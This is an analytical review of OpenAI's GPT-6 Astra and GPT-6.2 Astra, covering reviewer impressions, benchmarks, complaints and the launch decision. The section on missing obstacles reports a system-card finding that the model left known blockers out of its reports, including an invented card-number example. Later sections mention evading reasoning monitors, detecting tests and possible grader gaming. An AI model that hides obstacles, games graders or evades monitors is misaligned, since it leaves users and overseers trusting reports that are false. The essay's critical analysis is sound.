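OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might later see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Early reviewers mostly agreed that the model was very good but recommended it for different things.

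Latent Space had used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra by launch day, trying it on every practical job its staff could think of. They had it choose and train other models, read logs, and deploy and debug whole systems. It also helped label data, then used those labels to make further labelling more efficient. In some tests Astra directed other agents and checked their work, and it kept track of its task over billions of tokens in a single conversation. The staff concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of models that were "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". They left others to judge its results in science and computer security, saying they weren't qualified to do so.

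The prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) imply that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of new input, $50 per million of output, and $1 per million of cached input, which is text the model has already processed. At list price, twenty billion tokens would cost at least $20,000, and $200,000 if all of it were new input. Free access on this scale lets reviewers run tests that few of them would pay for, which improves their reviews, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

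Every was less convinced that Astra could build software on its own. One tester, Mike Taylor, had Astra write a course on AI from interviews with employees, and the result was close to the course he wanted to teach. Kieran Klaassen, who built Every's email assistant, got a cosy virtual island with a guided breathing exercise he had not asked for. Katie Parrott wrote in the newsletter that the team would try Astra for writing, consulting and visual prototypes, but "for a complicated product, we'd keep reaching for Fable 5.1".

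This review and Latent Space's could both be accurate, because they concern different kinds of work. An agent deploying a system can read the logs and try again until the system runs. Building a complicated product also takes hundreds of small decisions about what users would want, and no error message appears when one of them is wrong. Buyers would need to know which kind of work they want done.

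Matt Shumer, who reviews models on his own site, was the most enthusiastic about everyday use. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) recommended the model to almost anyone and found it smarter and more reliable than Claude Fable 5. He liked that it replied in plain English, "unlike a lot of recent models", because this made it easier to manage several agents at once. He also thought it was much better at understanding ambiguous requests. He still preferred Claude for design and some 3D work, and found Astra a little slow. Fable 5.1 came out after he wrote the review, so he added a note that, after some early testing, most of his opinions still held.

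Shumer's page carries an advertisement from BuildBetter, an AI company that offers his readers $1,000 in credits. The advertisement gives him no direct reason to favour OpenAI, but he, like Every, benefits from readers' interest in new models.

At least one later user agreed with the praise for how Astra operates a computer, clicking and typing in ordinary programs. Six days after the launch, Jozefiak (2026) wrote in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* that it was a generation ahead at this. He runs his own agent entirely on Anthropic's models and began by admitting that he prefers Claude, so his bias ran against that conclusion.

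### The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommended Astra "for your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra and needed fewer tokens for each task. These were the main results published within ten days of launch:

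| Benchmark | What it tests | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra | Tester or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in several steps | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost; 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work | 9 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost | OpenAI |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Mergeable code | Within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Sol, which cost about a fifth as much | OpenAI |
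| Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | Level with Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, behind it at the maximum | Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A mixture of tests | Level with Fable 5.2 | Epoch AI |
| Ember-0 | Robotics | 41%, against a previous best of 20% | Mowshowitz |

The comparison with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam slightly favors Astra because, as OpenAI noted, Fable's score excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called the first chart in the announcement comical because it showed Fable's cost at maximum effort, a setting he saw no reason to use. The tests that OpenAI did not run still put Astra about level with the best model from any company, so its scores can't be dismissed as the result of selective charts.

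The half-point gap on FrontierCode may be the most interesting figure for someone buying a coding model. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so buyers who wanted mergeable code had little reason to pay five times as much for Astra.

### What early testers complained about

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that people with early access repeatedly said the models got stuck in loops, abandoned jobs before finishing them, and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to follow.

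Theo Browne, the developer who had praised GPT-5 in 2025 and then taken it back, had GPT-6.2 Astra work on a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. After seven days the model had produced no improvement, and the project was 56% slower than when it started. The model then went another four days without making a change. Browne also complained that its explanations were unreadable.

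Speed is easy to measure, so this is more than a matter of taste. A careful programmer times the program after each change and undoes any change that slows it down, so after a week's work the program should be no slower than when they started. An agent that left the program 56% slower must have skipped that check, misread the timings, or accepted slowdowns in the hope of a larger gain that never came.

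The unreadable explanations probably made the damage worse, because someone supervising a long run has to decide from the agent's reports whether to let it continue. Given a plain report that three attempts have failed and the program is now slower, the supervisor can stop the run on the first day.

Even so, one failed project is weak evidence of how often the model fails. Suppose early testers run 100 long projects between them and the model goes badly wrong in 1% of them. The chance that at least one tester sees a bad failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and that failure will get more attention than the projects that went well. Together, the complaints Keverenge describes are stronger evidence because several testers reported similar behaviour in different work.

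Shumer had recommended GPT-6 Astra to almost anyone in September but would not recommend GPT-6.2, so a general dislike of OpenAI's models can't explain his later view. His September review had praised GPT-6 Astra's plain English and good grasp of the user's intent, while testers in November complained of confusing summaries.

Keverenge reports that other early testers praised Astra for noticing problems that other models had missed, for finding unconventional solutions and for ambitious 3D projects. Mowshowitz reconciles the positive and negative reviews by describing a model with very high intelligence and very low wisdom, which can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That fits many of the complaints, but not Browne's compiler, where the aim was obvious and the model still pursued the wrong approach for a week, so long, unsupervised runs may have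 been a separate weakness.

### Why good scores and bad reviews can both be right

Most benchmarks score only the finished result, not the experience of working with the agent to reach it. A confusing summary doesn't lower the score, because no one has to read it, and the time a person spends correcting the agent seldom lowers it either.

The extra time a programmer spends understanding a model's report can outweigh a saving on tokens. Suppose, using invented prices, that a task costs $3 in tokens with GPT-6 Astra and $1 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the programmer's time costs $60 an hour. The $2 saving covers two minutes of the programmer's time. If the new model's report takes five minutes longer to understand, the task costs $3 more in total, even though charts of token cost per task would show the new model as cheaper. A company that runs thousands of tasks with automatic checks and no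 human reader would keep nearly all of the saving.

Another explanation, from Mowshowitz, is that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If developers use such a grader in training, they may teach the model habits that raise its grades but annoy users. Astra might, for example, add extra features that a grader counts as thoroughness. This is plausible, and Mowshowitz reports that Astra often goes beyond what it was asked to do. But this explanation can't account for all of Astra's scores, since many coding tests run the program and check its output.

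### The obstacles missing from final reports

OpenAI's own tests found a fault similar to one that reviewers complained about. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception, which gives a model a task with an obstacle, such as a missing file, and checks whether its final report mentions the obstacle. For example, an agent might be asked to test a payment form with a file of sample card numbers. The file is missing, so the agent makes up some numbers, runs the tests, and reports that they all passed, without mentioning the missing file. Each statement in the report is true, but the user now believes that the form works with the file's numbers, which were never tested.

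GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its final reports in 22.28% of the coding tasks, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. This 11.2-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 11.09% is a simple share of runs, there were at least 433 runs, and with that many for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points.

The rate applies only to tasks that contain an obstacle. If one in ten real tasks had an obstacle, and the model behaved as it did in the test, about 2.2% of all its reports would leave out something important, up from 1.1%. A programmer who gave it 50 tasks a day would then get about one misleading report a day and wouldn't know which one it was.

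This supports the complaint that the model treats unfinished work as finished. It isn't evidence about the loops, the slower compiler or the bad prose. A report that mentioned every obstacle would pass even if no one could understand it. The test's name also suggests more intent than the figure can show. OpenAI advertised the new models as using fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned to be brief might leave out the sentence about the missing file, which would mislead the user even if the model didn't intend to. This is only a guess, but it would also help explain why people found the model's summaries hard to understand.

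Other measures of good behaviour stayed level or improved. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to highlights quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, a benchmark reported by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That was four times the previous best of 9.3%, set by Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A model can evidently become less candid about its failures even as it acts more carefully, so an overall alignment score would have hidden the fault.

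The tests are also becoming harder to trust. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The true rate of omissions in ordinary work could therefore be above 22%.

### OpenAI's reply

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI answered the critics on X. As Keverenge summarises the post, OpenAI had made substantial changes in the final three to four days before the launch, and Sottiaux believed some reviewers had missed them. He acknowledged that the company still had to improve the models' creative taste and ease of use.

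The dates make this a reasonable defence against part of Browne's complaint. If his two runs followed one another and ended by 17 November, the seven-day run was over by 13 November, about when the changes began. The 56% slowdown would then have come from an older version. The four days without a change could have involved either version. Browne would have to repeat the project with the released model to settle the question, ideally more than once, since two runs of the same version can also end differently.

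In 2025 Browne said that the released GPT-5 was not the model he had tested, and in 2026 OpenAI said much the same about the model its critics had tested. Either may be right, but readers can't check without knowing which version each reviewer used and when. Reviewers could publish their test dates with their verdicts, if their agreements allow it, and developers could announce when they last changed the model.

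The defence also raises the question of how thoroughly the final version was tested for safety. If OpenAI changed only the system instructions or the harness, most of the earlier safety results would probably still hold. If it trained the model further, outside evaluators had at most two working days with the final version, because 13 November was a Friday and the launch was on a Tuesday. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Browne had at least eleven days of access, longer than many safety evaluators get, but in that case most of it would have been to an earlier version.

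Sam Altman conceded more than Sottiaux did. In his launch-day post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and would make this a priority for upcoming releases. He added that the models' intelligence was extraordinary even if using them took "a little extra work". The post's timing means that OpenAI already knew about the weakness when it released the models.

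### What the feedback changed, and why OpenAI went ahead

Two changes to GPT-6.2 can be traced to faults described in OpenAI's own documents. The company found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It also added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the number of obstacles the models leave out of their reports. Codex users should therefore see fewer misleading reports than the 22% suggests, but a company that uses the model in its own harness would have to write similar instructions itself.

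The reviewers' influence is harder to establish. OpenAI may well have made some of the changes in the last few days in response to their complaints, since it would have had little reason to alter a model so late if everyone had been happy with it. But OpenAI's own staff, who had also been using the models, could equally have prompted a late fix. The clearest sign of the reviewers' influence is Altman's promise about future releases.

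After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let testers' poor impressions block a launch. In November 2026, the numbers looked good but several prominent testers had bad impressions. OpenAI's decision to launch anyway seems hard to reconcile with that promise.

OpenAI can defend releasing GPT-6.2 Astra better than it can defend releasing the GPT-4o update in April 2025. That update flattered ordinary ChatGPT users, who had no reason to expect it. The faults of GPT-6.2 Astra mostly waste the time and money of programmers and other professionals, many of whom would notice within a day or two. The testers also disagreed with each other, and OpenAI never said in its promise how many objections would be enough. OpenAI said that many of its own employees used Sol as their default model, which is also a kind of vibe check, though employees know the model's habits and can ask the people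 who trained it.

Competition and cost probably also mattered. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 earlier that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on several measures at a much lower price. A delay would have denied those savings to customers whose work the model did well. But OpenAI could have taken a milder step, such as releasing Sol on schedule and offering Astra as a preview, or telling customers at launch which kinds of long projects to keep on the older model. Altman's remark about a little extra work gave only a vague warning to customers who planned to leave an agent working unsupervised on a compiler for a week.

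OpenAI judged that both models had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that Astra was the first model it had released to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Because these thresholds measure dangerous abilities, a release process built around them can approve or block a model regardless of how much reviewers like using it.

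### What users found after the launch

Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz concluded that people using the released model were no happier than the early testers had been, which suggests that the late changes hadn't fixed the main problems. He wrote that feedback had been mostly negative and that "some people like it, but the majority do not". He still thought the model was highly useful to people who set up their work so that it didn't need to guess what they wanted.

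The posts Mowshowitz gathered count against Sottiaux's explanation, at least as a full answer, but they aren't a survey. They come from people who write about AI in public, many of whom had already read the early reviews, and annoyed users post more readily than satisfied ones. Mowshowitz had also considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, so he came to its successor with a low opinion. Usage figures would be better evidence, particularly the share of customers who tried GPT-6.2 Astra on real projects and then went back to another model.

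Opinion of the model may still improve, as programmers' opinion of GPT-5 did, partly because the tools around GPT-5 got better. The instructions OpenAI added to Codex are a similar improvement and could reduce complaints about premature or incomplete reports. Fixing loops that last for days may require training the model further.
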